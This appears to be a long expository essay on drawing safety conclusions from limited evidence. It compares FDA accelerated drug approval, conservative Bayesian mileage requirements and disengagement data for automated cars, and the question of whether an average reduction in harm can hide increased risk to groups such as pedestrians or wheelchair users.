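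The law directs the FDA to consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist, but it sets no minimum size for the effect. For *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) interviewed 15 people, including some from drug companies, insurers and patient groups. The interviewees saw a big effect on the surrogate as a sign that a drug would succeed and a small one as a bad sign. Yet in 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for a muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key agency staff thought levels of at least 10% of normal would be needed to predict a benefit, and the drug had produced less than 1%. Its maker missed the deadline for confirming that the drug works and still sells it.

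Approval makes the postponed evidence harder to collect, because patients have less reason to join a trial, where they might get a placebo, when a doctor can prescribe the drug. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of 104 unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. Later that year Congress gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Under the 2025 draft, the agency will generally use that power. It expects enrolment to have begun, with a realistic completion date and enough progress to make that date believable, and may sometimes want enrolment to be complete. Some rare diseases can be exceptions. Under an earlier draft, which RAPS covered, the FDA would refuse accelerated approval if no adequate trial of the drug's real benefit was feasible. That draft was still not final when Clinical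 Leader (2026) reviewed the policy in May, but the law is in force.

### How the postponed trials turned out

Accelerated approval has a mixed record for cancer drugs. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at 46 approved uses with more than five years of follow-up. Twenty had improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, 19 had not, and seven had no results yet. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% of the 46 had left the market.

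A drug can also receive full approval without such proof. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 48 conversions to full approval again relied on surrogates. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. The FDA counted the benefit as verified for 51, but there was evidence of longer survival for only 27.

However, Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, though some will have gained years and others nothing. Always waiting for survival data would have lost at least some of that added life.

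Drugs with large benefits also tend to reach full approval sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports a median of 2.3 years to full approval for drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a high clinical benefit, and 3.9 years for the others. This may be partly because a trial needs fewer deaths to detect a large effect, and companies may also push harder for a drug they expect to succeed. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) treats slow confirmation as a warning in itself. It also cites a study of four cancer uses that were eventually withdrawn from the market, in which the first negative results appeared between 12 and 113 months after approval.

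Withdrawal has become more common. The FDA withdrew approval for six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and for 25 since, mostly with the maker's agreement. An analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite found that the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. The recent average may be too low because it can't include drugs that the FDA has yet to withdraw. When makers contested the decision, the process took 11 months for Avastin in breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. Under the new procedure, it took seven months for the cancer drug Pepaxto.

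Avastin's surrogate was the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. Later trials found no gain in survival, partly because more patients died from the treatment. A surrogate for benefit can easily miss that kind of harm. Monitoring boards can stop a trial when such harms appear, but they don't protect patients who get the drug by prescription.

A failed trial doesn't always lead to withdrawal. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same muscle-wasting disease as Exondys 51, received accelerated approval in 2023. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved only 0.65 points more than those on placebo on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still gave the drug full approval for children who could walk, citing improvements on other measures that the trial was not designed to test, and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't.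 After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the drug's maker stop shipping it, then allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk.

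## How evidence about development adds to an operating record

Suppose two companies have each driven automated cars for 83 million miles without a death. The first company let an assessor study its design and testing beforehand, and the assessor was 90% confident that its cars would cause deaths at no more than a tenth of the human rate. The second company shared much less, so the assessor was only 50% confident of this. On cautious assumptions, the assessor can now be 95% confident that the first company's cars are at least as safe as human drivers, but only 68% confident about the second company's cars. The second company would need to drive about 327 million miles in total without a death to reach 95%.

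These figures come from *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method that Lorenzo Strigini and others, many at City, University of London, developed for software whose failure could kill people. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to automated cars. The method puts process evidence and outcome evidence on a common scale, so a regulator can estimate how many miles of driving a well-documented development process is equivalent to.

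### From confidence to miles

As with shrinkage, the choice of prior matters most when the data contain few deaths. A complete prior gives a probability for every death rate the car might have, and hardly anyone has good grounds for one. Zhao and colleagues instead ask the assessor mainly for a confidence θ that the car's true death rate is at or below a target ε. They then search all the priors that fit this statement and use the most pessimistic one.

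Suppose the regulator wants confidence c that the death rate is at most p, a bound less strict than ε. If the car has driven n miles without a death, the worst case is as follows.

1. If the car meets its target, assume that it only just does, so its death rate is exactly ε. A safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record, and the record would then count for more in its favor.
2. If the car misses its target, assume that its death rate is a hair above p. Such a car fails the regulator's test but is as hard as possible to tell apart from a good one.
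3. The chance of n miles without a death is then about e^(−εn) for the good car and e^(−pn) for the bad one.
4. Before any driving, the odds that the car is good are θ/(1 − θ). The clean record multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two chances, which is e^((p − ε)n).

The regulator needs the new odds to reach c/(1 − c). Solving for n gives

n = ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε).

The paper's theorem uses the exact term ln((1 − ε)/(1 − p)) where this version uses p − ε, but the two are practically equal for rates this small. In the paper's example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and c is 95%. The formula gives 69 million miles if θ is 0.9 and 476 million if θ is 0.1, and Zhao and colleagues report the same figures. The classical method behind RAND's mileage estimates, which uses only the driving record, gives 275 million. So good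 process evidence can replace about three-quarters of the driving, while an assessor with very little of it should ask for more miles than RAND's method gives.

The next table uses a rounder bound of one death per 100 million miles, again with 95% confidence. It also shows the chance that a car exactly at its target would drive the required distance without a death.

| Target ε, as a share of p | Miles needed if θ is 0.5 | Chance of no deaths | Miles needed if θ is 0.9 | Chance of no deaths |
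|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 327 million | 72% | 83 million | 92% |
| 0.2 | 368 million | 48% | 93 million | 83% |
| 0.5 | 589 million | 5% | 149 million | 47% |
| 0.9 | 2.9 billion | almost none | 750 million | 0.1% |

If p is the human death rate, the 80% system is in the row for 0.2 and the 10% system is in the bottom row. For the same θ, the 10% system needs eight times as many miles, so a regulator should ask for less driving when the advantage is large.

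But θ is the assessor's confidence that the advantage exists, and before the cars have driven very far, that confidence has to come from process evidence. A developer can't get the benefit of a small ε just by announcing one. A more ambitious target is usually harder to believe, and lower confidence greatly increases the mileage required. A developer that has given the assessor 90% confidence in a halving of deaths needs 149 million miles, while one that has given only 50% confidence in a tenfold reduction needs 327 million. Once the target is well below the bound, lowering it further hardly helps. If θ stays at 0.9, going from a tenth of p to a hundredth reduces the requirement by only about 8 million miles.

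The formula also never gives a bound stricter than ε, however far the car drives without a death, because the assessor started with no opinion about how far below ε the death rate might be. A developer that wants credit for a lower rate has to provide other evidence.

The method also has uses beyond cars, and it requires far fewer miles when the stakes are lower. For a farm or factory vehicle that may fail once in 1,000 miles, with a target of once in 10,000 and a θ of 0.9, Zhao and colleagues find that fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough.

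### When somebody dies

The bottom row of the table understates how hard it is to prove a 10% improvement. It lists 2.9 billion miles or less, compared with about 44 billion in the earlier calculation, because this test doesn't allow for any deaths, as the earlier one did. A car that is 10% safer than people would cause about 26 deaths in 2.9 billion miles, so its developer has essentially no chance of a clean record over that distance. Even with a θ of 0.9, the developer would succeed about once in 800 attempts.

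In the paper's example with a θ of 0.9, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 1 in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail. The most pessimistic prior after a death is one in which a good car has this minimum rate. A death in such a car would be extremely unlikely, so the death counts almost entirely as evidence that the car is bad. An assessor who was willing to assume that a good car is exactly at its target would require only about 500 million miles after one death.

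That large gap depends on an assumption about nearly perfect cars, so a regulator probably shouldn't take the 1.6 billion literally. But it does show that a prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues give examples of assessors who take the worst-case prior for one question, such as the average death rate, and reuse it for another, such as confidence in a bound. The second answer is then too optimistic.

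### Where the confidence comes from

In principle, the assessor estimates θ from the fraction of similar systems, built and checked in a similar way, that met their targets over long use, then lowers the estimate to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulation can raise it again.

For automated cars this history barely exists, and their software is harder to check. Engineers can check conventional code against its requirements, but not a neural network that learned to drive from examples. Zhao and colleagues therefore put most of their hope in separate safety monitors, which have a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop, and may not need machine learning. These monitors work better in a mine than in a city. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that dangerous situations in traffic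 can be hard to detect and resolve, and that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works without knowing which car it is monitoring.

Good engineering practice doesn't guarantee a high θ either. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both projects were expensive and included a lot of verification. If θ reaches 95%, the driving distance required by the formula falls to zero, so an assessor who is overconfident by a few percentage points can eliminate the road test.

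Regulators disagree about what to do when nobody can demonstrate the required safety by testing. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For software, Western regulators rely almost entirely on evidence that the manufacturer followed demanding development practices, and don't ask for a statistical demonstration that the software meets this target. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two separate "legs" of evidence, one on production quality and the other from independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider the nuclear approach more realistic, and note that it usually applies to systems with less extreme targets, since a power plant has several layers of protection.

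### Letting a fleet grow on its own record

A regulator may only need to know something more modest than the death rate, such as whether the cars will get through the next year without a serious accident. Bishop and colleagues answer this question with the same worst-case reasoning, starting from an assessor's prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults and a past record free of accidents. The table shows how much prior confidence the assessor needs in order to be 95% sure of no accidents over a given amount of further driving.

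| Future driving, as a multiple of past driving | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 7% |

An operating record adds almost nothing to a prediction that covers 100 times as many miles as the record does, so an assessor making one has to be about 95% confident before seeing the record. With 50% prior confidence, a company that has driven a million miles can rely on the next 200,000.

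The company can then "bootstrap", which means deploying in stages, with each safe period justifying a longer or larger one. With 92% prior confidence, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for a year can expect to run safely for five more. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the fleet will do that much driving in only about another year and a half. In one example, the company quadruples production after five years, and the period it can vouch for drops from 7.2 years to 4.5.

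Aircraft makers do something similar. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a new type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and hundreds of millions of flights in service. The test flights can't justify confidence in the whole lifetime, but together with the development evidence they might justify confidence in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. A safe record over those months then helps to justify confidence in the next six.

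In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argued that applying this to cars exposes other road users to undue risk, whether the initial confidence comes from test miles or from an argument that the car is "probably perfect". Phased release of software updates has the same problem. The slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) conclude that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". Koopman would instead build confidence on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

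The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bishop and colleagues think the method suits vehicles in mines or factories for their whole lives, but road cars only for an early period. They don't claim that an ordinary car on public roads could have a high probability of being free of faults, and they accept that a single accident would wipe out the confidence built up until then. Koopman's objection about the risk to other road users still applies, as it did to RAND's case for early release.

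### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner had already proposed a way to decide when to release self-driving cars despite this uncertainty. They start from the problem, which Kalra also raised, that nobody can establish how safe the cars are before they are in wide use. A company therefore can't confirm a positive risk balance at release.

They imagine a company that simulates 10 billion miles of driving, bases the simulations on 100 million miles of road data, and checks them with 10 million miles of real test driving. Nothing goes wrong, so the company can honestly say that its cars are safe as far as it knows. But an event that happens once in 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of never appearing in the road data and a 90% chance of never appearing in the test driving.

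One such event might not matter much, but there could be many kinds. If there were 20, each with that frequency, about seven would be missing from the road data, and cars in service would encounter one of those seven about every 14 million miles. If one encounter in five killed somebody, these unseen hazards alone would cause about as many deaths per mile as human drivers do.

Their answer is *positive trust balance*. The company should do as much testing and simulation as it feasibly can, and show that it engineered the car to established standards where they exist. The expected level of safety has to be acceptable at release, even if the uncertainty around it is uncomfortably large. In return, the company commits to reducing that uncertainty quickly. It has to track near misses and other early signs of trouble, connect them to the claims in its safety case, and fix their causes without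 waiting for crashes to accumulate. It also needs a strong safety culture, because without one there is little reason to trust its other evidence and commitments.

The company may present less outcome evidence at release if it presents more process evidence then and promises more outcome evidence later. This differs from the trade that developers who claim a large advantage usually propose. Koopman and Wagner do not accept the promise of later updates as a reason to release a poor product.

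They don't specify how confident the company must be or explicitly account for the size of the advantage. The size would matter in practice, because wide error bars around an expected 80% reduction may still exclude the human death rate, while the same error bars around a 10% reduction won't. Safety culture is probably the weakest part, because a regulator can check whether a company investigated the near misses it reported, but finding the ones it left out is much harder.

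### When the car or the road changes

All of these calculations assume that future cars will be the same as those that produced the record and will drive in the same conditions. Several safety engineers argued about this assumption in December 2025, in a mailing-list thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, after Peter Ladkin (2025) asked for comments on RAND's mileage paper.

RAND calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Derek Jones (2025) thought RAND had picked its numbers to fit a conclusion, and asked why it assumed only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass use at all, while Jones was asking how to judge a system already in mass use. Most types of airliner turn out to have good records, but the regulator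 certifying a new one has to judge whether it will be an exception that kills many passengers before its manufacturer fixes the design.

Koopman (2025) called the paper dated and listed reasons why past miles may not count, including software updates, perhaps weekly, and continual changes in the environment. Les Chambers (2025) went further, writing that changing a single line of code, or one parameter in a neural network, invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. Ladkin saw nothing dated in the mathematics and expected a Bayesian version to give similar results. Strigini considered the assumption that nothing changes normally wrong but still useful. A company's claim that fails with every past mile counted would certainly fail with fewer miles.

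Jones's arithmetic is right, and large commercial fleets now accumulate miles much faster than the 400-year estimate assumed. But his hypothetical fleet would drive only about 12 million miles between weekly updates. If Chambers is right that each update resets the count, the fleet would never reach the 83 million miles that even a well-documented car needs. Reaching that total would take seven weeks without an update, and known bugs might go unfixed during that time.

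Zhao and colleagues propose a middle course between discarding the old version's miles and counting all of them. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it matched human drivers' safety. The new version then needs no further driving if φ is 100%, about 19 million more miles if φ is 99%, and about 170 million more if φ is 80%.

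A 1% doubt adds so many miles to the requirement because, in the worst case, the old version could be nearly perfect while the new one just misses the bound, and the old miles would then contain no information about the new car. The figure for 80% is stranger, since it is more than the 69 million miles the old version needed with no earlier driving record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version had its own development evidence, the θ of 0.9, while the new version has only a comparison with the old one. A developer that wants to avoid the extra miles should produce development evidence for the update itself.

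Jones's fleet could drive 19 million miles in less than two weeks, so requiring 99% confidence in each update would make the problem manageable, but not if a new version came out every week. The remaining doubts also add up, because if each of 52 updates independently has a 1% chance of making the car more dangerous, the chance that none of them does is only 59%.

The same calculation applies to a car that moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a milder case, in which an unchanged car goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, so there is good reason to expect summer to be safer, and the paper sets φ at 90%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about 120 summer ones, and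 further winter driving adds less and less. A discount of about eight to one seems harsh for a move to easier conditions, and a company moving to harder ones would have even less to carry over.

The quality of the log also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets the car carry out a planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a crude log may record only that it failed. Being pessimistic about everything else may not make up for that missing detail. In an example with two failures, confidence in the monitor grew steadily with further correct decisions when the analysis ignored the type of failure, but stayed at zero when the analysis included it, unless the assessor had other evidence about how often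 each type could occur. The results apply only to periods between significant updates or changes in driving conditions.

### Harm that is missing from the record

Even a long and detailed record of an unchanged car leaves some harm out. The harm may be of a kind that nobody counted, or too rare to have happened yet. The earlier break-even figures, 80 injuries per 100 for the 80% system and 10 for the other, follow from a general rule. Let B be the harm that existing practice causes, r the rate ratio, and H the expected extra harm that the record omits, over and above any harm of the same kind under existing practice. The measured saving is B(1 − r), so the new system is worse overall if

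H > B(1 − r).

For a rare disaster, H is its yearly probability multiplied by the number of people it would hurt. The obvious candidates are faults that affect a whole fleet at once, such as the shared software failures Koopman and Widen warned about. Chambers gave the example of Cloudflare, an internet company that took down a large part of the web worldwide in July 2019 with one bad firewall rule.

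Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 13.5 deaths. The 80% system would prevent 10.8 of those deaths, and the 10% system would prevent 1.35. Now suppose a bad update could kill 50 people before the company stopped the cars. One such update about every 4.6 years would cancel the 80% system's benefit, and one every 37 years would cancel the 10% system's benefit.

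The larger advantage leaves much more room for bad updates, but the operating record can't show that they are rare enough in either system. To be 95% confident that a bad update happens less than once in 4.6 years, a company would have to wait about 14 years without seeing one. For once in 37 years, it would have to wait 111. A bigger fleet doesn't shorten the wait, because all the cars receive the same updates. Doubling the fleet would double the miles driven without testing any more updates, and a bad update would hurt about twice as many people.

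Long clean records can be misleading for a related reason. The formula for n treats every mile as an independent test. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rose at first as the clean record grew, then fell, eventually to zero. A very long run of successes starts to suggest that conditions have stayed easy, and in easy conditions even an unreliable system is quite likely to have such a run.

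Process evidence can address fleet-wide faults within weeks. A regulator can ask whether the company sends each update to a few cars first, whether it can stop the rest remotely, and what happened the last time it tried. Developers can also deliberately test rare conditions. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch gives the example of a car that is prone to misclassifying highway construction workers, and so to hitting them. Most stretches of highway have no workers, so the fault would barely affect the car's average safety. On a test track or in a simulator, testers can put road workers in front of the car all day.

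### Disengagements and heartbeats

Because deaths are rare, developers often cite a more frequent event. In tests with a human safety driver, this is usually the *disengagement*, when the driver takes over or the car hands over control. California requires companies to report disengagements, which have become less frequent over the years. Disengagements are a surrogate for safety, as tumour shrinkage is a surrogate for survival.

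Zhao and colleagues think it is wrong, and possibly dangerous, to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and some dangerous moments pass without anyone noticing. As the car improves, its driver is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall partly because the driver has stopped catching mistakes. A company can also lower the rate by discouraging its drivers from intervening. And a long downward trend doesn't show whether the latest update made the car much more dangerous.

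Medicine has a famous example of a badly misleading surrogate. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors were widely prescribing drugs to suppress those beats, confident that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the drugs with a placebo. Before assigning patients to either, the researchers gave them the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%.

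Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had the intended effect on the heartbeat, but patients taking them died about 2.4 times as often. The most likely explanation is that the drugs, while suppressing harmless extra beats, sometimes set off fatal rhythms in damaged hearts.

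Measured by the surrogate, the count of extra heartbeats, these drugs had at least as large an advantage as the 80% system. A doctor could not have predicted the extra deaths from the size of that advantage, because they came through a route that the count didn't measure. Only a trial that counted deaths could show whether the drugs were safer. The E-value wouldn't have helped either, since the fall in extra beats was not the result of hidden bias.

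Zhao and colleagues still think disengagement data can help a company plan its road tests, and that near misses can reveal flaws before anyone gets hurt. They would even let a forecast from such data contribute to θ, provided someone had first removed the spurious takeovers, added the dangers that drivers missed, and checked that earlier forecasts made with the same confidence had come true.

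## What an average improvement shows about subgroups

Even if an operating record includes every injury, the total can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose that 2 of the 100 people injured under existing practice are wheelchair users. The 80% system injures 20 people. If all 20 were wheelchair users, the developer could truthfully report an 80% reduction even though the system injured ten times as many wheelchair users as before. Nobody expects that to happen, but it is the worst outcome for wheelchair users that is consistent with an 80% reduction, and a smaller reduction would allow an even worse one.

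### The most that one group can lose

Let *s* be a group's share of the harm under existing practice, *t* its share under the new system, and *r* the overall rate ratio. If the group uses the roads as much as before, its own rate ratio is

*r* × *t* / *s*.

The share *t* can't exceed 1, so the group's ratio can't exceed *r*/*s*. A group therefore can't be worse off if its share of the present harm is at least *r*. That threshold is 20% of the present harm for the 80% system and 90% for the 10% system.

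| Group's share of present harm | Highest possible ratio, 80% system | Highest possible ratio, 10% system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 2 | 9 |
| 2% | 10 | 45 |

Koopman puts US pedestrian deaths in 2022 at 7,522, about 19% of the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. An 80% cut would leave 8,000 deaths, or 20% of the current total, so pedestrian deaths could rise by at most 6%, even if nobody else died. A 10% cut would leave 36,000 deaths, which could in principle include nearly five times as many pedestrians as now. Either cut would set a much looser limit on deaths in narrower groups, such as child pedestrians.

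Smaller increases are more plausible and harder to notice. If the 80% system injured 4 wheelchair users instead of 2, it would have to cut everyone else's injuries by only 84% for the total to stay at 20.

A regulator can also use the formula without knowing how many miles anyone drove, by comparing *t* with *s*. If the overall ratio is 0.2, a group is worse off only if its share of the harm has grown more than fivefold, but if the ratio is 0.9, growth of just over 11% is enough.

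*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash in this way, using reports from all US operators of automated cars, most of which don't publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. If driverless cars had 80% fewer crashes per mile overall, they would have about 89% to 96% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. Because the shares add up to 100%, some other types of crash would have fallen by less than 80%. Whether any type became more common per mile can't be determined from Jang's data, because that depends on the overall ratio of driverless to human crash rates.

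### How much groups are likely to differ

A more realistic calculation allows the effect to vary between groups. If the logarithms of the groups' rate ratios follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of groups have a ratio between 0.61 and 1.65 times the typical one. A group is worse off than before if its ratio is above 1. When the typical ratio is 0.2, that threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above it, and only about 0.06% of groups are worse off. When the typical ratio is 0.9, the threshold is only 0.2 standard deviations above it, and about 42% of groups are worse off.

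| Standard deviation between groups | Groups worse off, typical ratio 0.2 | Groups worse off, typical ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 42% |
| 1 | 5% | 46% |

(The typical ratio here is the middle group's. The overall ratio is a little higher, because the worst-affected groups add more injuries to the total. If 0.2 and 0.9 are overall ratios instead, the middle row becomes 0.03% and 32%.)

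The 10% system probably harms some groups even if its effects hardly vary. Whether the 80% system does depends on how much its effects vary between groups, which the average doesn't show. Assuming that the effects follow a normal curve is also too optimistic if a system has a specific weakness. If a car's software often fails to recognise wheelchairs, the average for everyone else is a poor guide to what happens to wheelchair users.

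Effects can vary partly because some people are already much safer than average. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, used a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,500 people. Drivers with a child in the rear seat had a third as many crashes per mile as drivers in general. If an automated car crashes equally often whoever is inside, the 80% system would still be 40% safer for those children than their present drivers, but the 10% system would crash 2.7 times as often as those drivers. These figures are rough, since they include minor bumps and parents may choose easier roads, but a threefold difference is far larger than the 10% system's advantage.

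An advantage can also come from something that benefits only some people. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, so nobody inside it could be hurt. Suppose that people inside the car suffer half of the injuries under human driving, and that half of the automated car's crashes happen when it is empty. Injuries would fall by a quarter even if the car drove no better than a person, and pedestrians would get none of the benefit. The effect seems substantial in practice. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 66% of the human ones and 28% of the driverless ones, but in 44% of the driverless ones with passengers.

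The size of an improvement can also vary with driving conditions. Jang describes a matched study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most situations, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk. The study included cars with driver-assistance features as well as self-driving ones, so it isn't direct evidence about robotaxis. Still, it suggests that a standard deviation of 0.5 may be too small for some comparisons.

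With drugs, a group can be worse off even if the rate ratio is the same for everyone. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from a disease by 20% but causes a fatal bleed in 1 patient in 100. Among severely ill patients, 30% of whom would otherwise die, it prevents 6 deaths per 100. Among mildly ill patients, 2% of whom would otherwise die, it prevents 0.4 per 100, fewer than it causes. A drug that cut deaths by 80% would prevent 1.6 per 100 mildly ill patients, more than it caused. To tell whether a group benefits overall, a regulator would need to know how common the fatal bleeds are.

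### Too few injuries and too many groups

Measuring the effect on a small group directly takes far more data than measuring the average effect. Proving that a system with an 80% advantage reduces road deaths at all takes about 520 million miles. Proving it for a group with 2% of the deaths takes 50 times as many, or 26 billion, even if the group benefits as much as everyone else. For a system with a 10% advantage, proving it for the same group takes 2.2 trillion miles, roughly what all US drivers cover in eight months.

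Testing whether two groups respond differently also takes more data than testing whether the system works. If each group has half of the injuries, detecting a difference between them as large as the overall effect takes about four times as much data as detecting the overall effect. If one group has only 2% of the injuries, it takes about 50 times as much.

Checking many groups creates the opposite problem, because some will look worse off by chance. In ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks published in 1988, aspirin reduced deaths by more than a fifth. To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers also divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra and strongly beneficial for everyone else.

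A result like that was likely to occur by chance. There were about 150 deaths per star sign, and with numbers that small, a drug as good as aspirin has about a 60% chance of looking harmful for at least one of the 12 signs. A drug that reduced deaths by only 10% would look harmful for about three of them. One that reduced deaths by 80% would almost never look harmful for any, so a large improvement leaves fewer false alarms to investigate.

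Some false alarms come from the way people record events. One of Jang's definitions of a serious crash included any crash that ended with a tow. Under that definition, backing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. With an overall ratio of 0.2, that would mean about twice as many of these crashes as under human driving. But operators tow automated cars that can't resume driving on their own, whether or not they are damaged. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious backing crashes were left.

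Drug regulators have long struggled with these problems. One consultation reply, quoted by a British regulator's statistician (Hemmings, in *Subgroup Analyses*), blamed subgroup analyses for "confusion and muddle in most reports of clinical trials". The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) nevertheless rejects assuming that a treatment works equally well for everyone unless a statistical test shows otherwise. Such tests often miss differences that matter to patients. The agency recommends a looser threshold than the usual 5% and treats a significant result only as a signal to investigate.

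What happens next depends on the overall result:

- If the trial is persuasive overall, assessors can generally disregard an odd result in a group when it has no plausible explanation, unless it is very extreme or another trial repeats it. They should consider it credible if there is either a biological reason to expect it or a repeat in other data.
- If the overall benefit is borderline and the company wants approval only for the patients who seemed to do best, it usually needs both of these, along with evidence that the group is medically meaningful and a benefit that meets the normal standard of proof.
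- If the trial failed, the company should usually run another one.

A strong overall result reduces the evidence required about subgroups. The company does not have to formally prove that the drug works in each important group, but the agency still expects it to decide before the trial which groups might respond differently, and to look at those first.

The agency accepts shrinkage as a way to moderate an unexpectedly good result in a subgroup, but not as grounds for dismissing an unexpectedly poor one. Chance exaggerates both, so the reason for the difference can't be purely statistical. The difference makes sense if overlooking a subgroup that the drug harms is a worse mistake than investigating a false alarm.

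### Whether one group may be left worse off

Suppose the data are good enough to show that a system increases the risk to one group while reducing total harm. People disagree about whether a regulator should allow such a system.

Koopman imagines US road deaths falling from 40,000 to 10,000, with every victim a child, to show that a lower total isn't enough. If such children made up 1% of deaths today, 25 times as many of them would die. The example is persuasive partly because the cars also speed and run red lights, which is a separate objection. Another case in the same essay avoids this problem. Affluent robotaxi passengers never die in crashes but pedestrians' risk triples, and total deaths fall by about 44%, to 22,600. The system that cuts deaths by 80% couldn't produce that outcome, because it would leave only 8,000 deaths.

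Goodall's vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, a trade-off that would be easier to miss. Across the US, it would cut total road deaths by about 2% and raise pedestrian deaths by about 1%. Goodall argued that benefits to one class of road user should not come at the expense of another, but left open whether some increases in harm might be permissible.

The European Commission's expert group recommended in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020) that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers, should face more risk than under conventional driving. The group based this on justice, and also held that nobody's fundamental rights, including the right to life, should be sacrificed for other social goods. Pedestrians have a particularly strong claim to this protection because they may bear the risk of a robotaxi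 without ever riding in one.

Their rule applies to every new model or update separately, so a developer can't use the rest of its fleet to offset a bad version. They also suggested requiring automated cars to reduce existing inequalities. For example, if cyclists die more often than their time on the road would predict, regulators could ask developers to show how their cars will reduce those deaths.

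The obvious reply is that the total number of deaths matters. In Koopman's first case, refusing the cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. The cars would also reduce the total years of life lost, even though children lose more years when they die. If each child loses 70 years and the average victim today loses 40, the reduction is 56%. Someone who would refuse the cars has to explain why the distribution of deaths matters more than these reductions.

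Another reply is that most people are drivers, passengers and pedestrians at different times. Someone who expects to be all three could reasonably accept more risk on foot in exchange for much less in a car. If pedestrian deaths triple and all others disappear, a person is safer overall as long as walking accounts for less than a third of their current risk of dying on the road. A typical American would probably gain, but someone who can't afford the robotaxis and walks everywhere would not.

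This argument doesn't work for lasting characteristics. Koopman and Widen list groups that might face increased risk, including road workers, people with sensory or mobility impairments, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing. A blind pedestrian, for example, doesn't drive at other times. A rule against risk transfer is therefore easier to defend for these groups than for pedestrians in general, although the European recommendation names only categories of road user.

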